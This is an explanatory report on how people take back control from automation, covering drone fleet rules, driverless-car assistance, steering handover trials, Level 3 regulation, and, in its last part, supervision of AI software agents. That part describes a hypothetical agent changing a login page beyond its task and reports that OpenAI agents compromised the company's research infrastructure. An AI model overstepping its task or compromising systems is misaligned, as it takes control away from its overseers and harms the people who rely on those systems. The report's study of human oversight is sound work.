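Large fleets also need permission to fly where nobody on the ground can see them. The FAA published Part 108, a proposed rule for routine flights of this kind, on 7 August 2025. By law it had 16 months, until 7 December 2026, to issue the final version. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July.

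The proposal moves responsibility away from individual pilots. According to Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA's BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance*, nobody would need an FAA pilot's certificate. Each company would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for safety and, where necessary, flight coordinators to monitor flights and intervene if needed. The proposal's reasoning, as quoted in DroneXL's *new faa drone rules part 108 explained* (2025), is that the industry increasingly relies on technology instead of human intervention to keep flights safe.

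This suits a fleet in which people rarely act. It also makes the flight coordinator's job resemble the one in ASSURE's model, but ASSURE left out the most demanding part of that job, handling several unexpected events at once. Companies would have to train their coordinators for this, because a general piloting certificate would no longer provide even a minimum standard.

Collision avoidance is also disputed. One person supervising 50 drones cannot watch for traffic around each of them. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances, but not near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened the public consultation in January 2026 with a notice, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, asking for more comments on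 this point. Ryan adds that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between crewed and unmanned aircraft.

Until the rule takes effect, the FAA still approves operations individually. RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) describes a waiver that lets the company Skyways fly an autonomous aircraft from Louisiana to an offshore oil platform. Badgi's *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) argues that Part 108 could make such flights routine for deliveries, inspections and emergency services, but that much depends on getting the safety arrangements right.

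In Europe, operators have to assess the risks of a planned operation using a structured method called SORA. Ley and Carnaroli report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency included the latest version, SORA 2.5, in the June 2026 revision of its guide to the rules. The method covers the training, competence and condition of remote crews, but it does not set a standard of human performance. National authorities and operators largely decide for themselves what is adequate. A company that wants one person to supervise several aircraft would presumably have to justify the number in its own assessment, so two companies could arrive at quite different numbers.

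### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A driverless taxi may also need remote help, for instance when a lorry blocks its lane or a police officer waves it through a red light. In remote driving, a person steers the car over a radio link and has to cope with the same kind of delays as remote pilots. In remote assistance, the person answers a question or suggests a route while the car continues to steer and brake. Because the assistant never steers, the motor relearning seen in the Stanford experiment does not arise, and the only difficulties are paying attention and understanding the situation.

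Assistance makes a high fan-out possible because the car needs only an occasional answer. Suppose each car can drive for two hours between requests and an answer takes 30 seconds. The simple formula gives 7,200/30 + 1 = 241 cars per assistant. An assistant with 150 cars would be busy about 62 per cent of the time, which is below the 70 per cent at which performance tends to suffer. With a request about every 48 seconds, the assistant would also have far more practice and less time to get bored than someone supervising a single car.

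A power cut that put out the traffic lights across a city would overwhelm this arrangement. If all 150 cars needed help at once, a single assistant would reach the last one after 149 × 30 seconds, or about 75 minutes. Five assistants would reach the last cars after 14.5 minutes, though in normal traffic each would be busy only about an eighth of the time. These figures are illustrative, but any fleet whose cars all need help in the same situation has this weakness.

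The wait is less dangerous for a car than for an aircraft, because a car can stop. A drone can hover only while its battery lasts, and in ASSURE's airspace emergency, drones that wait too long have to return or land elsewhere. But a stationary car blocks the road, and 150 of them could hold up ambulances and fire engines during the same power cut. Passengers may also get out in the middle of a junction. A fleet operator who counts every stopped car as safe would therefore underestimate the danger of a long queue.

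Assistants can also give wrong answers. They probably spend most of the 30 seconds working out what is happening in an unfamiliar street from a few camera pictures. Cummings and Mitchell identified a similar delay, the time a person needs to reorient after switching vehicles, but could not measure it separately. An assistant under pressure from a queue is likely to spend less time understanding the scene. If answers took 20 seconds instead of 30, the last car in the five-assistant example would wait less than ten minutes, but more of the answers might be wrong.

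If each of the 150 cars worked 20 hours a day, the fleet would make about 1,500 requests a day. Even if assistants answered only one request in 1,000 wrongly, they would mislead one or two cars a day. A car that treats the advice as an order may then drive into a flooded street or past a stopped school bus. If the car checks the advice against its own sensors, it can reject the advice, but it may then be stuck, since it requested help because it could not resolve the situation itself.

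The scenarios that Johnson and colleagues found for aircraft apply to cars with little change. An assistant may confirm that a junction is clear, but a pedestrian may step out before the answer reaches the car. The car should therefore remain responsible for anything that can change within a second or two, such as people and traffic in its path. The assistant can answer questions whose answers stay true for longer, such as whether a road is closed.

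## Which designs and rules make a handover safer?

A remote assistant can give a driverless taxi guidance without anyone taking the wheel, but the driver of a car with partial or conditional automation sometimes has to take over. That takeover can fail in several ways, and a remedy for one failure may do nothing for another or even make it worse. A louder alarm may rouse an inattentive driver but cannot correct an outdated internal model, and steering assistance does not help a driver who has fallen asleep.

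### Steering that responds the same at every speed

If drivers make mistakes because the car responds differently at a higher speed, engineers could try to remove the difference. A car with variable steering can raise its steering ratio as it speeds up, so that a given turn of the wheel always makes it rotate at the same rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for yaw-rate gain gives the ratio required:

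N(U) = U / (G(L + K·U²))

G is the gain the engineers want to keep. If the steering ratio is 15:1 at 40 km/h, keeping G the same at 110 km/h requires a ratio of about 41:1 in a car without understeer and about 20:1 in the understeering car from the earlier example.

This keeps only one part of the response constant, so designers have to choose which part the driver can rely on. The same turn of the wheel would still produce 2.75 times as much sideways acceleration at 110 km/h. Keeping the acceleration constant would require a ratio of about 54:1 in the understeering car, and the driver would have to turn the wheel more than seven times as far to follow the same bend.

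Earlier work cited in *The impact of steering ratio variability to road profiles on driver acceptance* (Kroes, 2019) suggests that adjusting the steering ratio to speed means drivers have to adapt less. Kroes's own simulator experiment shows that the type of road matters too. It used the same speed (80 km/h) and steering ratios (12:1 and 40:1) as the recordings that Staps reanalysed. Kroes measured how long the car would have taken to cross the edge of the lane if the driver had done nothing more, and averaged the lowest 15 per cent of these times. On a winding road, the average was 0.79 seconds with the more sensitive 12:1 steering and 0.58 seconds with 40:1. On a straight motorway the order reversed, with 3.8 seconds for 12:1 and 5.5 seconds for 40:1.

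These drivers had practised for seven minutes with each ratio and never took over from automation, so the experiment did not test whether variable steering improves poor handovers. Kroes also warns that drivers may need the more sensitive setting to swerve round an obstacle on a motorway. A car that switched abruptly between the two ratios while the automation was driving would recreate the Stanford problem. Kroes suggests that a gradual change might cause less trouble, but this has not been tested either.

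### A few seconds of supported steering

Another proposal is to let the driver's internal model adapt before the automation hands over full control. The driver steers for a while, and the automation keeps mistakes from becoming dangerous. If Held was right that people have to practise the action that needs correcting, this should prepare a driver better than watching the car speed up. Several trials have given drivers this kind of support, but none of those described below changed how the car responded from one period of manual driving to the next, so they cannot show whether support speeds up relearning.

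It might even slow relearning, because assistance that corrects an error also hides part of what the driver would learn from. In the trial-by-trial model described earlier, the error falls from 1 to 0.36 by the fourth trial. If the assistance hides half of every error from the driver, the error on the fourth trial is still 0.62. Good support would therefore leave small errors alone and act only when the car came close to the edge of its lane. It would also have to last for several steering movements, and a driver may make very few in ten seconds on a straight road.

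### Sharing the wheel

Supported steering is a form of shared control, in which the person and the automation act on the controls together and designers can adjust the balance between them. The simplest version blends two commands:

u = a·u(driver) + (1 − a)·u(automation)

Here u is the command that reaches the road wheels and a is the driver's share of authority, from 0 to 1. Suppose the car needs 20 degrees of steering and a driver who reacts late turns the wheel 36 degrees. If the automation correctly asks for 20 degrees and a is 0.5, the car receives 0.5 × 36 + 0.5 × 20 = 28 degrees, which halves the driver's error. But if the driver correctly turns the wheel 20 degrees to avoid an obstacle that the automation has missed, and the automation steers straight ahead, the car receives only 10 degrees.

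| Driver's share, a | Driver turns 36°, automation correctly asks for 20° | Driver correctly turns 20°, automation asks for 0° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24° | 5° |
| 0.5 | 28° | 10° |
| 0.75 | 32° | 15° |
| 1 | 36° | 20° |

Blending the driver's steering with the automation's helps only when the automation is right, and cars often request a takeover because the automation cannot handle a situation. Blending also reduces the effect of each extra degree of steering by the driver to a share a of normal, so raising a from 0.5 to 1 during a handover doubles the sensitivity of the steering. A careless design could thus make the driver's internal model of the steering outdated when it was not before.

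Haptic shared control avoids this. A motor applies torque to the steering wheel, the driver feels it and can resist it, and the road wheels follow the steering wheel as usual.

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested the blending rule with *a* fixed at 0.5. Thirty-two drivers followed another car through misty town traffic in a simulator. The automation's half of the steering and pedal commands came from a recording of an experienced driver. The car in front braked as hard as a car can on a dry road, either one second after the takeover request or, in the urgent version, at the same moment as the request.

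Sharing control lengthened the shortest time to collision in both versions. Two other measures, which account for how long the danger lasted, did not improve significantly. In the urgent version, 26 drivers gained more than 0.2 seconds, five changed little and one lost more than 0.2 seconds. Zhou and colleagues stress these individual differences and link the one driver's loss to mental overload, but a single case cannot establish that. Several drivers crashed in the urgent version with shared control, which is more worrying. Drivers generally braked later when they shared control, perhaps because they expected help. If the recording contained no emergency stop at that point, blending it with the drivers' input would also have weakened their braking.

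In *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020) report that who starts the handover affects how well shared control works. They tested 16 drivers at the University of Leeds with Nexteer, a maker of steering systems. The simulated car travelled along a motorway at up to 70 mph with cruise control on throughout, so only the steering changed hands. The drivers searched for arrows on a laptop for five minutes, and then either a recorded voice asked them to take over or they did so themselves after 280 searches. For the next 2, 7 or 15 seconds, the car either applied a strong torque to stay in its lane, gave weaker help against leaving the lane, or gave no help.

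With the strong torque, drivers who had started the handover themselves put almost 50% more effort into steering against the automation than drivers whom the car had asked to take over (146 against 100 in the study's units). With weak help or none, the two groups differed little. Maggi and colleagues therefore recommend that the automation keep a large share of authority only when it has started the handover. Even in those handovers, half of the participants held their lane less steadily after strong help was followed by none, apparently because they had left the steering to the car and then had to steer alone.

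The drivers next had to change lanes, sometimes with another car in the blind spot. The crash rate after the 15-second phase was 50 per cent lower than after the 2-second phase and 32.5 per cent lower than after the 7-second phase. The comparison pooled all the kinds of help, including none, so the whole benefit could come from more time at the wheel rather than from sharing control. The simulator's single screen also made it hard to see the other car. Drivers who "started" the handover were following an instruction, and someone who grabs the wheel out of distrust might resist the automation even harder.

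Only one of these trials took place in a real car. Lv, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, had 26 people take over at 10 m/s (36 km/h) in a test area. The car estimated each driver's attention, muscular readiness and quality of control. A torque on the wheel guided the driver towards the right movement while control was poor, then made only slight corrections once it improved. In the comparison runs, the autopilot's torque faded at a fixed rate.

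The average time from the takeover request to steady steering fell from 8.0 to 4.4 seconds when drivers stayed in their lane, and from 7.9 to 4.4 seconds when they changed lanes. Lv and colleagues report a reduction of 51.25 per cent for staying in lane, but their averages give 45 per cent. The interface's motor was acting on the wheel while the steering settled, so it may account for part of the improvement. The experiment included no emergencies and was run at 36 km/h, which is slow for a motorway handover.

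A newer approach adjusts the driver's authority continuously. In *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025) treat the driver and the automation as players in a game, each choosing a steering torque to keep its own cost low:

cost = ∫ (Q·error² + R·torque²) dt

Q sets how much a player minds straying from the planned path, and R how much it minds effort. To transfer control, the software raises the driver's Q and lowers the automation's as α, the driver's share, increases. In the adaptive version,

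α = 1 − min(0.5 + k₁·|position error| + k₂·|heading error|, 1)

so the automation helps more whenever the car strays. The formula has an odd consequence. With no error at all, α is 0.5, and any error lowers it. Even a perfect driver therefore never has more than half the authority until the transition ends, when α jumps to 1.

Shehmar and colleagues tested the method on lane changes at 120 km/h. In a double lane change, sharing control equally reduced the total error by 10.64 per cent compared with an instant handover, and the adaptive rule reduced it by a further 14.44 per cent. These handovers were simulated, with a mathematical model in place of a human driver. The researchers fitted the model to recordings of ten people who had each driven a simulated car manually in two runs. It represents a driver who steers optimally for their own preferences, and it does not account for distraction,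 such as having just looked up from a phone. The researchers leave tests with people to future work.

Together, the trials provide reasonable support for gradual haptic help in planned handovers that the car starts, but the evidence for sharing control in emergencies is mixed.

### Better alerts and watching the driver's eyes

Shared control is of little help if the driver has not noticed the takeover request. Berger and colleagues cite studies in which combined visual and audible alerts worked better than either alone, and in which drivers took over more accurately when they had more time. Earlier alerts therefore help, but the car must predict its limits further ahead, so some requests will prove unnecessary and drivers may start to ignore them. The car also cannot alert the driver to a failure that the automation has not detected.

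An alert can also specify which task is coming. Berger and colleagues compared cues that announced either a lane change or a speed change with cues that announced only that some task was coming. Forty-five people watched videos of a moving car and responded by pressing keys. They took 585 milliseconds on average after an informative cue and 628 after an uninformative one. In half of the trials, they first had to decide whether a string of letters was a word, which stood in for a ringing phone. This interruption cut the advantage of the informative cue from 50 to 37 milliseconds.

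A car at 30 m/s travels 1.2 metres in 40 milliseconds, much less than the distance lost when a driver is surprised. The key presses also left out most of a real takeover, such as finding the wheel and working out what the traffic is doing. Informative cues might save more time in a real takeover by showing the driver where to look, but they could also misdirect the driver if the car's assessment of the hazard is wrong.

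Cameras that track the driver's eyes or head can show whether an alert is needed. In many Level 2 cars, the automation warns inattentive drivers and eventually hands control back to them. In *Adaptive automation*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) compared that approach with its opposite. Thirty-one people steered a simulated car at 70 km/h and changed a CD at intervals. In the "forced" version, the automation steered until the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and then it switched off. In the "backup" version, the driver steered, and the automation took over when the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds. It returned control once the driver had looked at the road for a total of 4.5 seconds.

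| Version | Median of each driver's largest distance from the lane centre | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual steering throughout | 2.49 m | 8 |
| Automation as backup | 1.67 m | 22 |
| Forced manual steering | 3.14 m | 1 |

The backup clearly did better than both forced and manual steering, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant. Giving drivers the wheel because they are not looking at the road is a poor way to keep the car in its lane. Cabrall and colleagues also found no sign that the threat of losing the automation keeps drivers attentive, as carmakers might argue. Drivers in the forced version seemed to look away slightly more than those who steered manually.

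The forced version did poorly partly because of a mismatch like the one at Nogales. The simulator's steering wheel did not move with the automation, so when control returned to the driver, the car's steering jumped to the angle at which the driver was holding the wheel. A wheel that turns with the automation would prevent this.

Drivers who had the backup looked away more, which was safe because the simulated automation never failed and the road was empty. The backup is meant to compensate for inattention, but with less reliable automation it could also encourage inattention.

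### Practice

Drivers who rarely steer may also lose skill. Berger and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers braked less as they gained experience of takeovers, and a real-road study in which drivers took over faster with experience. In Madigan and colleagues' study, drivers pulled out more smoothly after about six attempts. People adapt faster to a change they have met before, so practising takeovers at different speeds should also help with outdated internal models, though none of these studies tested that.

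Airline pilots have been taking over from automation for longer than drivers have. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported a test of 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying skills were mostly intact after years of automated flight. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. If drivers are similar, they would need practice in reading traffic quickly and deciding what to do, as well as occasional practice in steering.

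Regular practice at scheduled handovers may not make a driver any better prepared for a sudden one. Someone who takes over at the same motorway exit every day gets used to ample notice. Simulators can stage sudden failures, as airlines do in their training, but most countries don't require such training for a driving licence. The gaps in the Nogales pilot's training show that professionals can lack practice too.

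### When nobody takes over

Some drivers will not respond to any alert, so the car must be able to make a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The main international standard for Level 3 cars is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed. It applies to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

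The regulation distinguishes planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. For a planned event, the car must issue the takeover request early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. For an unplanned one, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The car must keep driving in the meantime. It must also switch off any film or game on its built-in screens, and operate the lights, wipers and demister so that the driver can see. Drivers can override the system at any time.

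If the driver does nothing, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the minimal-risk manoeuvre, unless a severe failure occurs, in which case it can start at once. The car then slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 130 km/h would cover about 360 metres in the ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking, stopping after roughly 19 seconds and 520 metres. From 60 km/h, it would stop after about 14 seconds and 200 metres.

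Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to respond to a takeover request. In the Leeds simulator, 95 per cent of drivers who were prompted to take over did so within 8 seconds, even without a time limit. But ten seconds would not have been enough for the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, and steadying the car in its lane can take much longer than responding.

A car that stops in a motorway lane at night may be hit from behind. The regulation therefore allows the car to change lanes during the manoeuvre and lists hard shoulders and emergency refuges among the possible stopping places. But a car that can reach the hard shoulder by itself needs better side and rear sensors than one that only brakes in its lane.

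The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. A Level 3 driver may be reading and still count as available. The check should detect someone who has fallen asleep or moved to the back seat, but it does not ensure that the driver knows what the traffic is doing.

Switzerland opposed the higher speed limit of 130 km/h as counterproductive while it was revising its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h, according to records collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulations. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals either. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

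Level 2 cars, whose systems assist a driver who remains in control, come under different rules, *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). A third set of rules covers automated driving systems in general. A GlobalAutoRegs record from January 2026 describes a proposal to stop applying Regulation 157 to lane-keeping systems approved under this third set. Carmakers could then choose between meeting detailed requirements for one kind of system and giving a more general demonstration of safety.

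### Who is responsible during a handover?

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role, the user-in-charge, for the person who must be ready to take over driving. While an authorised system is driving, the user-in-charge generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, and an authorised company is responsible instead. This gives the company a strong reason to design handovers well.

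The Act requires the authorisation rules to ensure that the user-in-charge can perceive a request to take over and has enough time to prepare, but it does not set that time in seconds. The car must drive safely during that time and must cope if nobody takes over. The government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

The user-in-charge loses this immunity as soon as the time allowed for the takeover has passed, but regains stable control of the car only gradually. A driver could therefore be held legally responsible for a swerve caused largely by having just taken over. Regulation 157 requires cars to store a record of exchanges between the system and the driver, which could help a court establish who had control. The record would be less useful for judging whether the driver had had time to regain stable control.

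### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

Few Level 3 cars have reached buyers. Honda leased about 100 in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, initially for speeds up to 60 km/h, then up to 95 km/h from 2025. BMW followed in 2024 with a system for traffic jams. In January 2026, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class after weak demand and focused on a more capable Level 2 system. But China approved its first two Level 3 models for limited use in December 2025, and General Motors has announced a car for 2028 that would let drivers take their eyes off the road.

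The argument for skipping Level 3 is that people stop paying attention when they have nothing to do. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, gave up on handovers after tests in 2013 and decided to build cars that never need a passenger to drive. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that employees testing the cars at motorway speeds had napped, put on make-up and used their phones. Laboratory evidence on surprised drivers also supports skipping Level 3.

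A Level 3 car already has to stop safely if the driver does not respond. If it can do that well in all the conditions it is designed for, the driver adds little to its safety, and the car is in effect Level 4. Otherwise, its safety depends on a driver who is allowed to watch a film while the car drives.

Makers of Level 3 cars have good answers to part of this criticism. Google's testers napped when they were supposed to be supervising, which counts at least as much against Level 2 cars, which require constant attention and have sold in far greater numbers. A Level 3 driver gets a request to take over and several seconds to respond. In a traffic jam at 60 km/h, the car can stop in about 35 metres, among other slow traffic. Mercedes and others also argue that drivers gain useful time and that responsibility is clearer when the manufacturer answers for the car while it drives itself.

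These answers are persuasive for slow motorway traffic but less so as speed rises. At 130 km/h, the car covers more ground before it stops, a stationary car in the lane is far more dangerous, and the steering response may differ more from what the driver last experienced. A Level 3 handover is safest in slow traffic, but a system restricted to traffic jams is useful for only a small part of most journeys, which may help explain why so few people bought one.

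Skipping Level 3 would still leave some handovers. A privately owned Level 4 car needs a driver when it leaves the roads where it is permitted to drive itself, and that driver may not have steered for an hour. But the car can wait in a lay-by until the driver is ready, so the driver can start from a standstill. At low speed, a steering mistake does little harm, and the driver can get used to the steering as the car speeds up.

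## What carries over to taking control back from other AI systems?

A driver whose car waits in a lay-by has time to get ready, and people who take over from software often do too. A software agent is an AI program that works through a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, without an instruction for each one. Suppose a developer asks an agent to move an online shop's customer accounts to a new database. Two hours later, the developer notices that the agent is also rewriting the login page, which nobody asked for, and stops it. Half the accounts have moved, 40 files have changed, and the developer has to finish the job.

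Two difficulties from cars and aircraft carry over well to other AI systems: the system has changed while the person was not following it, and one person may have several agents to deal with. Lack of time carries over only partly, because software can often wait. Loss of skill is plausible but harder to demonstrate, and motor adaptation probably does not apply.

### Work the person has not followed

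Like a relief crew, the developer first has to find out what has already happened. Some accounts are in the old database and some in the new one, and the reasons for the 40 changed files may not be obvious. A mismatch like the one at Nogales is also possible. If the shop already reads from the new database, correcting an address in the old one has no effect.

Agents seldom ask people to step in. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of its turns. Users pushed back after roughly 46 per cent of prompts, mostly by correcting the agent once it had finished a turn. Most of these corrections therefore resemble unannounced handovers. The sessions cannot show how many problems users missed.

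Most of these users had little to catch up on, because only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes. The developer's two-hour gap is unusual. But the code may need careful checking even after a short gap. Sessions where people left the coding to the agent introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote the code themselves. The tasks may have differed too, so the agent may not explain the whole difference.

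People also intervene in longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use AI agents. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the sessions and left out those with an uncertain outcome. The figure counts a one-line correction the same as a complete takeover, and it does not show whether the agent would have failed without help.

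Better displays could make catching up easier. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes interviews with people who used a tool that shows an agent's steps as a tree beside the conversation. They typically began with the conversation, used an overview to find the relevant part of the work, and then examined the details. One participant valued being able to ask about the current state without stopping the agent. The agent's answer is much like a handover briefing and may likewise leave out mistakes that went undetected, so the developer should still count the accounts in both databases.

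### Many agents and one reviewer

Researchers at OpenAI already have more agents at work than they could follow closely. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If a person needed one minute to follow three minutes of an agent's work, following all the agents' work would take slightly more than the whole working day. The limits on fan-out also apply, since several agents may need help at the same time.

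Code review provides the best evidence of what happens when there is more work than supervisors can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the product. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

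The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

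The total amount of human review increased, which these percentages don't show. The next table combines them with the growth in volume, assuming the earlier percentages applied in early 2025.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

By this rough calculation, people commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, while the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

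The share of the company's pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may also have caught many of the problems that people would have found.

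Even so, nobody is prepared to take over a change that nobody has read. The study did not test such takeovers; it looked at approving finished changes, which is easier than completing half-finished ones. It also covers only one company, which had no limit on spending for commercial AI tools, so reviewers may be under less strain where people use agents less.

One remedy is for agents to stop and ask at the right moments. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65 per cent of developers wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that agents should identify where a person's choice would change the rest of the task, and that current systems do this poorly.

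Too many requests would recreate the problem of alarms that people ignore. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", where people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The Decoder reports that, in an Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions. Experienced users gave it more freedom but did not intervene much more often. They may have learned when to trust it or become less careful. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) similarly cautions that more chances to intervene do not always make collaboration easier.

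One question before the agent changed the login page would help the developer more than 40 requests to edit a file. However, the survey only records what developers say they want, and an agent that has misunderstood its task may not recognise when to ask.

### Software can wait, but not always safely

A Level 3 car can wait only a few seconds for its driver to take over before it has to act by itself, but a developer can stop a coding agent and read its changes hours later. This extra time is the largest difference between the two kinds of takeover, and it removes much of the danger of a slow response.

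AI training can be paused for weeks, unlike an aircraft in flight. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

Pausing an AI system can also be less disruptive than it seems. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing power allocated to that class of model fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. Because computing power can move to other models in this way, stopping one system does not necessarily reduce the amount of AI work that people have to supervise.

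However, people can pause an agent only once they notice a problem, and by then OpenAI's agents had already done their damage. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, cannot be reversed. Stopping partway can also do harm. If the agent in the example copies an account before deleting the original, a badly timed stop may leave a customer in both databases, and later purchases may update only one. A safer agent would move accounts in small batches, and its minimal-risk manoeuvre would be to finish or undo the current batch before halting.

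People may also lack time for reasons unrelated to the software. A pull request can safely wait for days, yet the reviewers in the study by He and colleagues approved more and more of them without comment. The volume of work, and perhaps the target, put pressure on them. A manager's deadline for a new database may also keep a developer from spending an afternoon reading, even when the delay would be safe.

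### Do people lose the skills they need?

Developers who rarely write code might lose skill, as pilots who rarely fly by hand can. He and colleagues write that sustained reliance on AI can erode the ability to evaluate, debug and check its output. The work they cite for this, by Lüders, Krużycki and Brandt, is a conceptual framework that can explain how such a loss might happen but does not measure it.

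They also cite research by Fawzy and colleagues, which found that the ability to check AI output remains concentrated among experienced developers and that access to AI widens the gap. Novices may therefore be failing to acquire the skill, which is a different problem from experts losing it. Either problem would leave the developer in the example less able to finish the job, but an expert might recover with a little practice, while a novice would have to learn from the beginning.

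Other work in the same review links AI assistance to a weaker understanding of the code it helped to produce. This differs from lost skill, because a developer who cannot explain the agent's 40 changes may still be an excellent programmer who has not read them yet.

A controlled test would have developers fix faults without AI, both before and after several months of working with it, and compare them with colleagues who kept coding by hand. Counting pull requests can't replace this test, because it measures what people produce with AI. The test with airline pilots gives some reason for concern, because their hand-flying held up better than the thinking that manual flight requires, and finishing the database move is almost entirely thinking.

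### Why motor relearning does not carry over

The warned drivers in the Stanford experiment still had to adapt because the steering wheel responded differently. The developer's keyboard and mouse respond as they did before the agent started. The code has changed, and the developer can learn about the changes by reading it.

A driver's "internal model" concerns movement, so the term may not apply to a developer's outdated understanding of a program. None of the studies of software agents described here tests for motor adaptation or an aftereffect, and research on reaching and steering does not show that the same process governs reading or planning.

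Some mistakes could look similar. A developer used to an agent that tests every change might forget to run the tests after taking over. But this is a lapse of habit, like the pilot pressing the wrong button, and an on-screen note could prevent it. Motor adaptation might matter again if a person had to take over a physical movement from the AI system, such as by guiding a robot arm with a joystick.

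### What Article 14 requires

European law will require some AI systems to allow people to intervene. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including some used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, and the oversight measures must suit its risks, autonomy and context.

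The company that supplies the system must enable the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
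- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state"

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

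These duties do not apply yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the amended *Article 113* sets later dates for the part that contains Article 14. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products under Annex I.

Cars and unmanned aircraft come under Section B of Annex I. According to the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, the Act does not directly govern systems in that section for most purposes, but the laws for each sector will include corresponding requirements later. The agent in the example would probably fall outside Article 14 as well, because moving a shop's accounts is not in itself a high-risk use.

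### Does a power to intervene make people able to?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to understand a system as well as stop it, and Article 26 adds training and support. But neither sets a minimum time for taking over, a maximum number of systems per person, or a performance standard for overseers. UN Regulation 157 at least gives a driver ten seconds to take over in most cases. Under the Act, a company could supply a working stop button and good instructions and still give one employee more decisions than anyone could check properly.

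The case for keeping people as a fallback rests on events that designers did not foresee. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues cite a review of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55 per cent of the incidents, and in over 45 per cent of those, the pilots had no checklist or set procedure for the fault. So in roughly a quarter of all the incidents, the pilots had to work out a response themselves. Neogi and colleagues expect a new class of electric aircraft to depend on this ability for the foreseeable future.

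Those incidents are a favourable sample, because the review selected events in which the pilots succeeded. The pilots were also highly trained, on board, and usually responsible for a single aircraft. Someone who supervises a dozen software agents may be highly trained too, but lacks the other two advantages.

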